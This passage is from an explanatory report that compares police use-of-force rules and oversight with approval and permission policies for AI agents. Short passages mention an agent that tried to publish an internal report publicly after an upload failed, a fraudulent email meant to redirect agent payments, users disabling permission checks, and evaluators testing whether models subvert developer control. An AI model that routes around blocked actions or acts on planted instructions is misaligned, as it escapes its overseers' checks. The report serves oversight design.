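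The reviewer would also delete the false account from the supplier database and remove any note that describes the email as a good source of bank details. A month later, the company could send its agents a harmless imitation of the criminal's email and see whether any of them tries to act on it.

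## Answering to courts, regulators and outside reviewers

The payments company's executives can overrule its review panel only in writing, but they could also abolish the panel. Philadelphia's police leaders similarly dropped their department's own shooting rule in 1974. A policy binds the organization that wrote it only if someone outside can penalize a breach or stop the organization from quietly changing the rule. For police departments, that outsider is usually a court or the US Justice Department. Companies that run AI agents answer to courts, regulators and customers, and two AI developers have recently let outside evaluators work inside their offices.

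### A broken rule is not a constitutional violation

People who sue US police in federal court over an officer's use of force usually have to show that the force was unreasonable under the test in *Graham v. Connor*. Showing that the officer broke a department rule is not enough. The Supreme Court gave the main reason in *Whren v. United States* (1996), after plainclothes officers in an unmarked car stopped a truck in Washington, D.C., and found crack cocaine. Their department let such officers make traffic stops only if a violation immediately threatened someone's safety. The defendants argued that a reasonable officer would have followed that rule. The Court unanimously disagreed, partly because Fourth Amendment protection should not vary from place to place as police rules do.

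Courts treat training similarly. In *San Francisco v. Sheehan* (2015), police had shot and wounded a woman with a mental illness who threatened them with a knife. The Supreme Court held that the officers had qualified immunity even if they had ignored their training on how to approach someone in her condition. Qualified immunity protects officials from paying damages unless they violated clearly established law.

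A department's policy carries more weight in state negligence claims, because they depend on whether the officer took reasonable care. Under a California statute, breaking an internal policy does not by itself create a presumption of negligence unless the government formally adopted the policy as a regulation. But the statute does not stop a jury from hearing about the breach.

### When the policy itself causes the harm

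In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), New York City employees challenged a policy that forced pregnant workers to take unpaid leave before it was medically necessary. The Supreme Court held that people can sue a city if its policy or custom caused a violation of their rights, but that a city is not liable merely because it employs the person who committed the violation.

The plaintiff still has to prove that there was a violation. In *Los Angeles v. Heller* (1986), a jury had found that an officer did nothing unconstitutional, so the claim against the city failed too, whatever its rules on force allowed. Together, these decisions produce four basic outcomes in federal court:

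| | The force was constitutional | The force was unconstitutional |
|---|---|---|
| **The officer followed the policy** | Neither the officer nor the city is liable | The officer may be liable, and so may the city if its policy caused the violation |
| **The officer broke the policy** | Neither is liable, but the department can discipline the officer | The officer may be liable, but the city usually is not |

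The bottom right outcome has exceptions. Because *Monell* covers customs as well as written policies, a city that routinely tolerates breaches can be liable despite a strict rule. It can also be liable if its failure to train officers showed deliberate indifference to people's rights. Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, so a plaintiff who loses against the officer for that reason may still win against the city.

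A strict rule that a department enforces gives the city some protection, because an officer who breaks it is acting against city policy. Philadelphia in the late 1970s would have been in a weaker position, because its leaders openly rejected a state limit on shootings.

### The worry that strict rules help plaintiffs

Some police advisers think a policy stricter than the Constitution requires creates legal risk, because a plaintiff's lawyer can show the jury the policy and then show that the officer broke it. The most influential advocate of this view is Lexipol, a private company founded in 2003 that writes policies and training for police. Eagly and Schwartz (2022), in *Lexipol's Fight Against Police Reform*, report that the company serves more than 3,500 US law enforcement agencies, almost a fifth of the total, and writes policies for 95% of California's police departments.

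Lexipol's standard policy stays close to the constitutional test. It does not require officers to exhaust reasonable alternatives before using force, and it advises against shooting at moving cars without banning it. Bruce Praet, a co-founder, said one of the company's "secret sauces" is that it rarely uses the word "shall". He told The Appeal that agencies "should not become more restrictive" than the rules officers have learned from the Supreme Court. In a white paper, Lexipol argued that a stricter policy can confuse juries into judging an officer by the wrong standard.

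Lexipol's training has the same emphasis. In one exercise, an officer approaches a man who is swinging a baseball bat outside a tavern. The man rushes at the officer, who shoots and kills him. Trainees then decide whether the officer had a legal duty to try less deadly force first, and Lexipol's answer is no. The exercise does not address whether the officer could have kept a greater distance.

Eagly and Schwartz reply that this approach may expose officers and agencies to more liability. Better rules can prevent some of the incidents that lead to lawsuits. Suppose a department faces 20 lawsuits over force each year and loses 30% of them, or 6. If a stricter rule cut the number of lawsuits by a quarter, to 15, the department would pay out more than before only if it lost more than 40% of them, assuming the average payout stayed the same. Lexipol's argument leaves out the number of cases,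 which matters as much as the chance of losing each one.

Advice to keep to the constitutional minimum can also leave officers misinformed when the law changes. Since 2020, a California statute has allowed deadly force only when necessary. Praet told subscribers that the standard was the one they had followed for 50 years. But the district attorney of Riverside County, who decides whether to prosecute officers there, said in a state training video that he would "use the necessary standard". An officer who relied on Praet's account could misjudge what force the prosecutor would accept.

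The worry has some basis, since a jury in a negligence case may well hear about a broken rule. It is a good reason to avoid promises that nobody intends to keep, but a weaker reason to leave out a rule that would prevent injuries, especially as almost half of the largest city police departments now have some version of a necessity standard.

### When courts borrow the department's standard

Courts may also treat a department's policy as a guide to what force is reasonable. In *The Endogenous Fourth Amendment* (2019), Osagie Obasogie and Zachary Newman argue that police departments help shape the constitutional rule that people usually assume they only put into practice. Departments write policies that repeat the vague constitutional test and add qualifications that suit the police. Federal judges then often cite, rely on or defer to those policies, and so the departments' preferences become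 part of constitutional law.

Part of their evidence is a study of policies in the 75 largest US cities. According to the summary in *Police Use of Force Policies Across America* (Sutton and Dahir, 2025), every policy referred to the reasonableness test, but only 17% required force to be proportionate and 31% required officers to exhaust alternatives first. About half required officers to try to calm the situation. The rest of their evidence comes from reading how courts used such policies. These readings support the claim that judges borrow from departments, but they can't show how many cases would have ended differently under a stricter policy.

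If Obasogie and Newman are right, police departments have little legal incentive to write strict policies. Following a loose policy may help persuade a judge that an officer acted reasonably, while after *Whren*, breaking a strict one does not prove that the officer acted unconstitutionally. Their companion article, *Constitutional Interpretation Without Judges*, concludes that when judges defer to department policies in this way, they let the police make constitutional rules for themselves.

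Courts that borrow from police policies can also raise the standard. In *A Tactical Fourth Amendment*, Garrett and Stoughton (2017) see promise in lower-court rulings that use police policies and research on tactics to judge liability. They also find that several prominent agencies have adopted detailed policies for avoiding force. If courts compared an officer's conduct with those policies, a department would gain less from keeping its own policy vague.

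Companies face a similar question in negligence cases, where courts consider what others in the same business do. *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) suggests that following common practice is not a complete defense. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm. They had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, but few other tugs had them either. The court still held the owners liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an obvious precaution. So the payments company can't assume that matching its competitors' weak policy on agents will protect it from liability.

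### Consent decrees

A lawsuit over one injury usually ends with a payment and leaves the policy unchanged. A consent decree goes further because it is a court-supervised reform agreement whose terms the department can't change alone. Since 1994, the Justice Department has been able to sue police departments that show a pattern or practice of violating people's rights. Many of these cases end in a decree that covers policies, training, reporting and discipline. An independent monitor typically reports to the judge on the department's progress, and supervision ends when the judge is satisfied or approves the parties' agreement to end it.

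Garrett and Stoughton note that some departments with detailed policies on avoiding force adopted them in response to such decrees. A decree changes many things at once, so its effect on injuries and deaths is harder to isolate than that of a single rule. If officers begin to report force more honestly, recorded force can rise even while actual force falls. Counts of deaths and lawsuits depend less on officers' own reports, though lawsuits may come years after the event.

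Federal supervision also depends on who runs the federal government. In 2025, the Justice Department announced it would withdraw its findings of constitutional violations and close its investigations in Minneapolis, Louisville, Phoenix, Memphis and four other places, according to Sutton and Dahir. Minneapolis still had a second supervisor, because a state court enforces its separate agreement with Minnesota's human rights agency, but cities with only a federal investigation did not.

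### Who is liable for an agent's actions

An AI agent has no legal personality, so nobody can sue it, and claimants usually sue the person or company that deployed it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot wrongly told a grieving customer that he could apply for a reduced fare after his flight. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information, but the same argument would probably also fail for an agent that moved money.

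Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly at fault. US law on electronic transactions allows automated systems to form a binding contract even if no person reviewed it. So if the payments company's agent orders the wrong software license, the company can't assume that the contract is void because nobody approved it.

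The division of responsibility among several companies is less settled. The PocketOS deletion involved a cloud provider, a coding tool, the developer of the model behind that tool, and a startup that had created the credential. Their contracts may matter more than general principles, since software suppliers commonly limit their liability. Partnership on AI's *AI Agents & Global Governance* lists unclear liability among the gaps that could undermine international governance of agents.

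The European Union has updated its rules on defective products to cover software, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put them into national law. The rules let people claim compensation for destroyed data, but not for data used professionally. A business like PocketOS would therefore have to rely on its contracts or other national law.

*Monell* would not help the payments company, since it concerns governments. A private employer is generally liable for negligence by employees doing their jobs, even if they broke its rules. The company's authorization policy is also likely to be evidence in a lawsuit. If the policy requires a manager to approve a payment and the permission layer lets the agent skip that step, the customer's lawyer will point to the gap. The company can reduce this risk by writing only rules it enforces and keeping records that prove it enforces them.

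The company can also choose to make its policy binding. If its contracts promise customers that an agent will never pay an account that has failed a fraud check, it can't drop that rule without breaking or renegotiating them. If it advertises the promise and ignores it, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, can treat the advertisement as deceptive. Only the most important rules should go into contracts, because the company will need to revise the rest as its agents change.

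### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some approval practices for high-risk systems, including many of those used to hire workers, assess people's creditworthiness or decide on public benefits. An agent that pays suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, but one that the payments company used to decide which people get credit probably would.

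A provider of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it goes wrong;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- ignore, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

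The organization that uses the system must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and generally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower). For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, the law requires an approval chain in which two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

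These duties do not apply yet. Most were due to begin in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. They now start on December 2, 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

The Act's emphasis on competence and automation bias fits the results of Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Naming an overseer would not show that the oversight was effective. A company could use the extra time to test its own approvers and keep the results for a regulator.

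Governments have also published guidance specifically for agents. Singapore's 2026 framework, for example, recommends blocking risky tools outright. It is voluntary, but a court or customer could still use it to judge whether a company had taken sensible precautions.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two AI developers have gone further than the law requires by giving outsiders access to their internal work. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. The six METR employees have company equipment and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access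 to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require redactions within categories set in advance, and it decides which material belongs in those categories.

METR's first results show how much that power can matter. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether METR chose the right one. METR could still disclose that evidence had been redacted and describe it in general terms.

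The arrangement has not prevented public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted an earlier review under weaker terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, they worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication altogether, but it removed nothing. The later evaluators' deeper access probably led to more redactions because it gave them more confidential evidence, so the number of redactions alone is a poor measure of openness.

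In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' control. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

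Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a six-week pilot to examine OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff. OpenAI can refuse requests for more access, but Transluce will report which ones it refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings, including those the public can't see, go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company.

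### What these evaluators can't do

Critics doubt that such evaluators can restrain a company that invited them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. It also cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to that of resident bank examiners, but a bank can't make its examiners leave. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes OpenAI's pilots but says they fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman pledged in September.

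Outside reviewers also lack agreed standards. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. An accountant can check a company's books against established rules, but an AI evaluator often has to rely on judgment, which outsiders can assess only if they see the evidence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for evaluators' access or reporting, and no settled way to fund them.

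An authorization policy for agents is easier to audit than the risks METR studies. A reviewer can test whether the permission layer blocks a payment to an account that failed the fraud check, and two reviewers should get the same answer. The payments company could hire an outside firm to run such tests each year and compare a sample of approvals with the log. Their contract could let the company redact account numbers and credentials but not findings, and require the firm to disclose any test the company refused to allow. The board would get the full report, and customers would get a summary. If the company ended the contract early, the firm could tell customers why.

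## Side effects of strict rules

A rule that passes an audit for blocking what it is meant to block may still do more harm than good. Opponents of strict rules argue that they endanger people, slow useful work and push harm somewhere else. Police groups make all three arguments. The Peace Officers Research Association of California (PORAC), an officers' association, writes in *Evaluating Police Consent Decrees* (2026) that court-supervised reform suppresses proactive policing, lets violent crime rise and drives officers out of the job, while departments spend their effort "checking boxes". Software engineers complain similarly about permission prompts. According to Anthropic, constant prompts at the software company Gusto were pushing engineers toward turning the checks off altogether.

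### Tasers and guns

The best evidence on whether a strict rule shifts harm elsewhere concerns Tasers, weapons that subdue people with an electric shock. One argument against restricting Tasers is that some officers will use a gun instead. Dallas had this dispute after its police chief limited Taser use in 2005 to people who were attacking someone or trying to. Union leaders complained that the rule allowed Tasers only in situations where a handgun is more reliable, according to Voice Media Group's *Weeks after Dallas PD Announces Looser Taser Policy*.

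A survey of 259 US police agencies supports the unions' position. Ferdik and colleagues (2014), in *The Influence of Agency Policies on Conducted Energy Device Use*, found that agencies with looser Taser rules used Tasers more and had fewer fatal shootings. They suggested that departments at least consider loosening their rules, but warned that the study's design could not show cause and effect. For example, officers in agencies with looser rules may meet fewer armed suspects.

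Two other studies seem to favor strict rules. According to Shelfer's summary, Bishopp, Klinger and Morris (2015) found in *An Examination of the Effect of a Policy Change* that officers used Tasers less under a stricter rule. Rockwell, Bishopp and Orrick (2020), in *Do policy and training changes influence patterns of police use of force?*, studied a large southwestern department, probably Dallas, that loosened its Taser rule in 2015. Reported force incidents rose afterward. The department introduced training in how to calm situations at about the same time, and the study had no comparison group, so the rise can't be attributed to the Taser rule alone.

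All three findings can be true because they concern different outcomes. Suppose an invented police department has these yearly totals:

| | Strict Taser rule | Loose Taser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Taser uses | 50 | 150 |
| Other force short of shooting | 400 | 410 |
| Fatal shootings | 5 | 4 |
| All force incidents | 455 | 564 |

The loose rule triples Taser use and raises total force by almost a quarter, but one fewer person dies in a shooting. Whether it looks better than the strict rule depends on whether a researcher counts force incidents or fatal shootings. To choose between the rules, the department would have to weigh one life against the injuries in 109 additional incidents. It would also have to count deaths from Tasers, which were involved in 442 wrongful death lawsuits that Reuters examined.

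### Whether strict Taser rules lead to more shootings

Newer studies disagree on whether the drop in shootings is real. US appeals courts changed their positions on Tasers in different years, so the political scientists Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck compared changes in police killings across the courts' regions. This is a stronger design than a survey at one point in time. UC Merced's *Judicial Decisions on Electronic Control Devices and Police Escalation of Force* (2024) reports that police shot and killed more people when a court became stricter about Tasers.

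In March 2010, Chicago's police department began giving Tasers to patrol officers, after largely restricting them to sergeants. Ba and Grogger (2018), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force*, found a large increase in Taser use but no evidence that officers fired their guns less. Fewer officers were injured, but the number of injured civilians did not change. At first, officers seldom used Tasers in place of other types of force, and they did so more often only after the department retrained them.

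One of the court decisions helps explain the disagreement. In 2011 Ronald Armstrong, who had schizophrenia, left a hospital in Pinehurst, North Carolina, and wrapped himself around the bottom of a stop sign. An officer shocked him five times with a Taser, and he died soon afterward. In January 2016 a federal appeals court ruled that the force was unconstitutional and police may not use Tasers on people who pose no immediate safety risk. Over the next year Taser use fell by 47% in Baltimore and by 95% in Norfolk, Virginia, according to *How Civil Immunity Lawsuit Led to Limits on Taser Use* (2017), a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal. The manufacturer warned that fatal shootings could increase. Ken Wallentine, a former law enforcement chief in Utah's attorney general's office, thought the ruling meant police should "slow down".

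*Evaluating the 4th Circuit's decision to limit officer use of Tasers* found that after the ruling, officers used Tasers less and threatened people with guns more, but fewer suspects were injured. Shootings were too rare to analyze.

How often officers use a gun in place of a Taser probably depends on which Taser uses a rule forbids. Few officers would shoot an unarmed man for holding on to a stop sign, so a ban on shocking him would mostly reduce Taser use without leading to shootings. A ban that also covers someone advancing with a knife is more likely to lead to gunfire. The unions' objection would then be a good argument against the broadest restrictions but a weak one against the rest.

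The evidence on officers' own safety is also mixed, but the effects look small. Officer injuries did not rise after New York restricted shooting in 1972. *Do Changes in TASER Use Policy Affect Police Officer Injury Rates?* found that the monthly rate of officer injuries in Dallas rose modestly after the 2005 Taser restriction, with differences between patrol divisions. Together with the fall in police injuries in Chicago, this suggests that limits on Tasers carry some risk for officers, which has not been shown for limits on shooting.

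### When officers stop doing the work

Officers can also respond to a strict rule by doing less. The clearest case is Los Angeles (Prendergast, 2021, *Drive and Wave*). After a scandal over crimes by an anti-gang squad, the police department began in 1998 to investigate every complaint against an officer, however implausible. Complaints rose sharply, and more officers lost their jobs. Officers responded by staying in their cars and leaving suspects alone, which they called "drive and wave". By 2002, arrests per recorded crime had fallen by 40%.

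In November 2002 the department let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, and by 2006 arrests per crime had returned to their 1998 level. Public opinion is an unlikely explanation, because the department made the change to deal with a backlog of cases and did not publicize it. In the county sheriff's department, which had not changed its rules, arrests per crime barely changed in either period, even in areas surrounded by the city police's territory.

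Homicides in the city rose by 49% from 1998 to 2002 but did not rise in the sheriff's territory. Over the next three years, homicides in the city fell by 30%. Prendergast concludes that the withdrawal probably affected homicides, but is cautious because the trends in the two areas already differed before 1998.

He attributes this to a complaints system that punished officers for acting wrongly but seldom for failing to act. A suspect could complain about rough treatment, while the victim of a crime that nobody investigated had little influence. Even an officer who meant to behave properly could face a complaint if an arrest got out of hand, so the safest choice was to do nothing.

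Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, found a different result in Seattle, where the federal government investigated the city's police in 2011. During the investigation, officers made 24% fewer stops on their own initiative, but serious crime did not detectably rise, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2% to 3%. Over 90% of the reduction came from traffic stops and stops for suspicious activity, which had made up only 55% of stops. Officers seem to have dropped work that did little to prevent crime. They also wrote 26% longer arrest reports, perhaps to protect themselves.

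In Chicago, police oversight reduced misconduct without reducing officers' work. Ba and Rivera (2019), in *The Effect of Police Oversight on Crime and Allegations of Misconduct*, found that serious complaints fell after police union memos led officers to monitor themselves more closely, while crime and officers' effort did not change. A later version of the research, in *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023), links the change to two unexpected court rulings that hardly anyone outside the department noticed. But after a major scandal, officers made fewer stops and crime rose. Ba and Rivera argue that earlier studies mistook the effects of public outrage for those of oversight. According to Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*, Kyle Rozema and Max Schanzenbach found that Chicago officers committed less misconduct after investigators upheld a complaint against them,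 with no evidence that they withdrew from work.

PORAC's figures on crime are weaker evidence than any of these studies. PORAC compares the three years before a consent decree with the three years after in four cities, but doesn't compare them with similar cities that had no decree. It also reports that New Orleans police took 146 minutes to respond to calls in 2023, up from 51 in 2019. But the city's decree began in 2013, and the department lost about a quarter of its officers between 2019 and 2023, though PORAC would argue that the decree helped drive them away. *De-Policing* (Edwards and Rushin, 2025) used a larger dataset with a comparison group and found no evidence that federal intervention made police withdraw. It also found that, years later, crime had fallen in the affected cities relative to the others.

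The Los Angeles case shows that a badly designed rule can make officers withdraw, with serious consequences. The rest of the evidence suggests that oversight doesn't have to cause this. A department can lower the risk by dismissing baseless complaints quickly and examining serious failures to act as well as wrongful actions.

The payments company's review procedure has some of the same imbalance. A panel of three examines each bad action that an approver allowed, but nobody examines harmless requests that an approver refused. A cautious manager could avoid every panel by refusing anything unusual. The company could add five refused requests a week to its random sample and let a team or a supplier appeal a refusal.

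### How people get around permission prompts

Programmers who find a permission check tiresome have an easier option than an officer does, since they can often turn it off. Anthropic's figures for Claude Code from June 2026 show how common this is:

- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.
- 62% of users had at some time turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
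- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written their own rule to allow some shell commands without asking.
- 5% had a rule that allowed any shell command, and another 43% had one that in effect did the same.

The last group had typically allowed every command that starts a programming language such as Python. A Python program can delete files, send data to a stranger or run any other command, so this permission is broader than it looks. Anthropic does not say whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all these users or only of those who had written a rule. They are probably shares of all users, since they add up to 48%, just under 49.5%. In that case, almost everyone who wrote a rule had removed most of the protection. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

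Some of these choices may have been sensible, since an engineer who runs an agent on a disposable computer with no valuable data loses little by turning off the prompts. The figures describe how people set up the tool and don't measure how much harm followed. Still, a company can't assume its approval rule is working just because the software offers an approval step. If a quarter of the sessions at the payments company skipped the prompts, a policy that relied on them would not apply to those sessions.

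The permission layer described earlier is harder to bypass. It holds the bank credential, so the agent can't make a payment without it, even if an engineer turns off the coding tool's prompts. Prompts that a user can dismiss are best kept for actions that could harm only that user.

Agents also look for other routes when a check blocks them. The Claude agent that tried to publish an internal report on a public website did so only after an ordinary upload had failed. A refusal with no acceptable alternative can therefore lead to a more dangerous action than the one it prevented.

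### What delay and refusal cost

Prompts also take up users' time. Anthropic reports that users at business customers that adopted auto mode submit about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). This may partly be because busier or more skilled programmers chose auto mode, and more pull requests do not necessarily mean more useful work. Still, dozens of interruptions a day very likely slow people down.

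Automated checks also have drawbacks. In one set of tests, agents finished about a quarter fewer tasks with the FORGE system. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions have included a blocked action since the company adopted auto mode. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate work, but the percentage doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

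A company can estimate whether holding an action for approval is worth the delay. The benefit is the chance that the action is bad, times the chance that the approver will catch it, times the harm it would do. The cost is the approver's time plus whatever the delay costs. Suppose 2% of the requests in each row below are bad, the approver catches half of them, and a ten-minute review costs $17:

| Action | Harm if bad | Expected benefit of holding it | Review and delay | Worth holding? |
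|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large supplier payment | $20,000 | $200 | $17 + $30 | Yes |
| Customer refund | $40 | $0.40 | $17 + $2 | No |
| Locking an account that a thief may be using | $500 | $5 | $17 + $1,000 | No |

The refunds still need a limit on their total, since many small mistakes can add up. The account lock is different because waiting is more dangerous than acting. A thief can keep using the account until someone approves the lock, while a customer locked out by mistake can be let back in. A strict approval rule for actions like this endangers the people it is supposed to protect, which is similar to what police unions say about limits on force.

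### Finding side effects in a company's data

Each of these problems leaves traces in records that a company already keeps, but often outside the permission layer's log.

| Side effect | What to compare | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Harm moves elsewhere | All deletions of production data, whether by agents or by people | Agents delete less, but the total hardly changes |
| Useful work stops | Tasks finished as a share of tasks requested | The share falls only in teams that the rule covers |
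| People avoid the checks | The bank's and database's own records against the permission layer's log | High-impact actions that the log doesn't contain |
| Delays do harm | Time from request to decision, and deadlines missed | Long waits, followed by approval of nearly everything |
| Protective action comes too late | Security incidents in which an agent was waiting for approval | Damage that grew during the wait |

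Suppose the payments company starts requiring a manager's approval whenever an agent deletes production data. Agents' deletions fall from 30 a week to 12. But engineers who don't want to wait delete data by hand instead, and their deletions rise from 5 a week to 21, so the total falls only from 35 to 33. A report that covered only agents would show a 60% drop and make the rule look successful, even though most of the risk has moved to engineers, whose commands no permission layer checks.

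To detect withdrawal, the company can copy Prendergast's methods. He divided arrests by crimes, since arrests can also fall when there is less crime, and the company should likewise divide finished tasks by requested ones. He also compared the city's police with a neighboring force under different rules, and the company can compare teams that have the new rule with teams that don't yet have it. If the share of finished tasks falls, someone should check which tasks disappeared. Losing automated reports that nobody read would be like Seattle's lost traffic stops, but a buildup of unpaid invoices would be a reason to change the rule.

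The settings files of coding tools are worth reviewing every month. The company can count the sessions that start with checks off and search for allow rules that cover a whole programming language. It should ask the engineers why they made these changes before it forbids them. If most of them were tired of approving the same harmless test command, a rule that allows only that command would remove the reason for the broad one.

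### When to loosen a rule

A high number of complaints is not enough reason to loosen a rule, because a rule that prevents serious harm may also be annoying. The case for loosening a rule is much stronger if people would then use a safer alternative in place of the dangerous action. That was the argument for looser Taser rules, but the Chicago study found that officers used Tasers often once they had the option, and not in place of gunfire.

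At the payments company, archiving could be the safer alternative to permanent deletion. An archived table disappears from the live system, but anyone on the data team can restore it within 30 days. Suppose the company lets agents archive data without approval but still requires a manager to approve permanent deletions. A mistaken deletion costs $100,000, a mistaken archive costs $200, and 1 in 300 of each is a mistake. If agents archive 80 tables a week, 20 of which they would otherwise have permanently deleted, the expected loss from deletions falls by about $6,700 a week, before counting any mistakes the manager would have caught. The archives add an expected loss of about $53 a week.

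If none of the 80 archives replaced a deletion, the company would have the $53 cost and no benefit. It should therefore count permanent deletions as well as archives. It also has to keep the alternative safe. An agent that could shorten the 30-day period, for example, could turn an archive into a deletion. Even a much safer option can do harm when people use it more often. Weeks after Dallas loosened its Taser rule in 2015, a man died during an arrest in which an officer had used a Taser, though the cause of death was not yet known.

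Anthropic's move from permission prompts to an automated check is another example of loosening a rule because a better safeguard exists. In August 2026 it made auto mode, which uses this check, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, after tests in which the check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. Users see fewer prompts, but some protections are stricter. Auto mode ignores any allow rule broad enough to run arbitrary code, so a user's old permission for every Python command no longer lets the agent skip the check. The check is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside address.

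A user who still wants to take one of these blocked actions has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. That makes the choice deliberate, but the check no longer covers the action, so a company that adopts such a tool should also limit its engineers' own credentials.

Rockwell and colleagues advise police departments to measure the results of policy and training changes, because these can have unintended consequences. Their study also shows why a company should change one thing at a time. If the payments company allowed archiving in the same week that it retrained its engineers, it could not tell which change had affected deletions. It could instead allow archiving for half of its teams for two months and decide beforehand what would end the trial, such as an archive that nobody could restore.

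## Measuring whether the policy reduces harm

A two-month trial can show whether archiving reduces deletions, because the payments company's agents delete data every week. Showing that a rule reduces serious harm takes longer, because serious harm is rare. Researchers who study policing have tried to address this by comparing many departments at once. Their results conflict, for reasons that also apply to a company's records of its agents.

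### Eight rules and a claim of 72%

The best-known claim comes from Samuel Sinyangwe, a co-founder of the police reform group Campaign Zero. In 2016 he compared 91 large city police departments, as The Intercept's *Here Are Eight Policies That Can Prevent Police Killings* (2016) describes. He checked which of eight rules each department had:

- Officers must try to calm a situation before using force.
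- A scale, called a use-of-force continuum, matches types of force to levels of resistance.
- Officers may not use chokeholds, or may do so only in narrow circumstances.
- Officers must give a warning before they use force.
- Officers may not shoot at moving vehicles.
- Officers must exhaust the alternatives before using deadly force.
- Officers must stop colleagues who use excessive force.
- Officers must report all force, including threats with a gun.

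Each additional rule was associated with 15% fewer police killings, and Sinyangwe calculated that having all eight could mean 72% fewer. His work was the basis for 8 Can't Wait, a campaign that in 2020 urged every US city to adopt all eight rules.

No department had all eight rules, so the 72% figure is an extrapolation. It is roughly what you get by applying a 15% reduction eight times, which leaves 27% of the killings. That calculation assumes that each rule reduces killings by the same percentage, whatever rules a department already has. But a department that already makes officers exhaust the alternatives may gain little from a separate rule on warnings.

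The comparison behind the 15% is also weak. Critics cited by Gizmodo objected that it covered too few departments and only 18 months, a period that included the protests over a police killing in Ferguson, Missouri. Shelfer adds that Sinyangwe adjusted for other differences between cities when he analyzed killings, but not when he reported that officers were safer under stricter rules. The 8 Can't Wait campaign's website now makes the more modest claim that restrictive policies are "associated with fewer police killings," and it acknowledges how hard it is to make departments enforce them.

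### When the counting rule matters more than the policy

Shelfer's study of 114 departments tested versions of the same eight rules and found no link between strict policies and less force. He counted all recorded force, from punches to shootings. He estimated that departments with stricter policies used 4% less force per arrest, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% less to 68% more, so the study neither supports nor refutes Sinyangwe's claim.

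Some departments recorded all physical force, while others recorded it only if someone was hurt or claimed to be. After adjustment for other differences between departments, those that recorded all force reported 85% more force incidents. Most of that gap probably comes from differences in counting rather than in how officers behaved.

*Can 8 Wait?* (McCreary, Craig and colleagues, 2022) reached a more favorable result. It compared 65 Florida agencies and found fewer force reports in those that required officers to calm situations, exhaust alternatives or follow a continuum. Among Shelfer's departments, by contrast, those with a continuum recorded about a third more force than those without, although the gap was not significant after adjustment. McCreary and colleagues warn that they had few observations. Their statistical model also assumes that counts vary only as much as chance would make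 them. Force counts usually vary more than that, so the model can overstate how certain a link is.

The rules were also hard to determine in both studies. Many of the Florida rules applied only "when feasible". One department in Shelfer's study described a continuum in an annual report but left it out of its written policy, so he recorded the department as having none.

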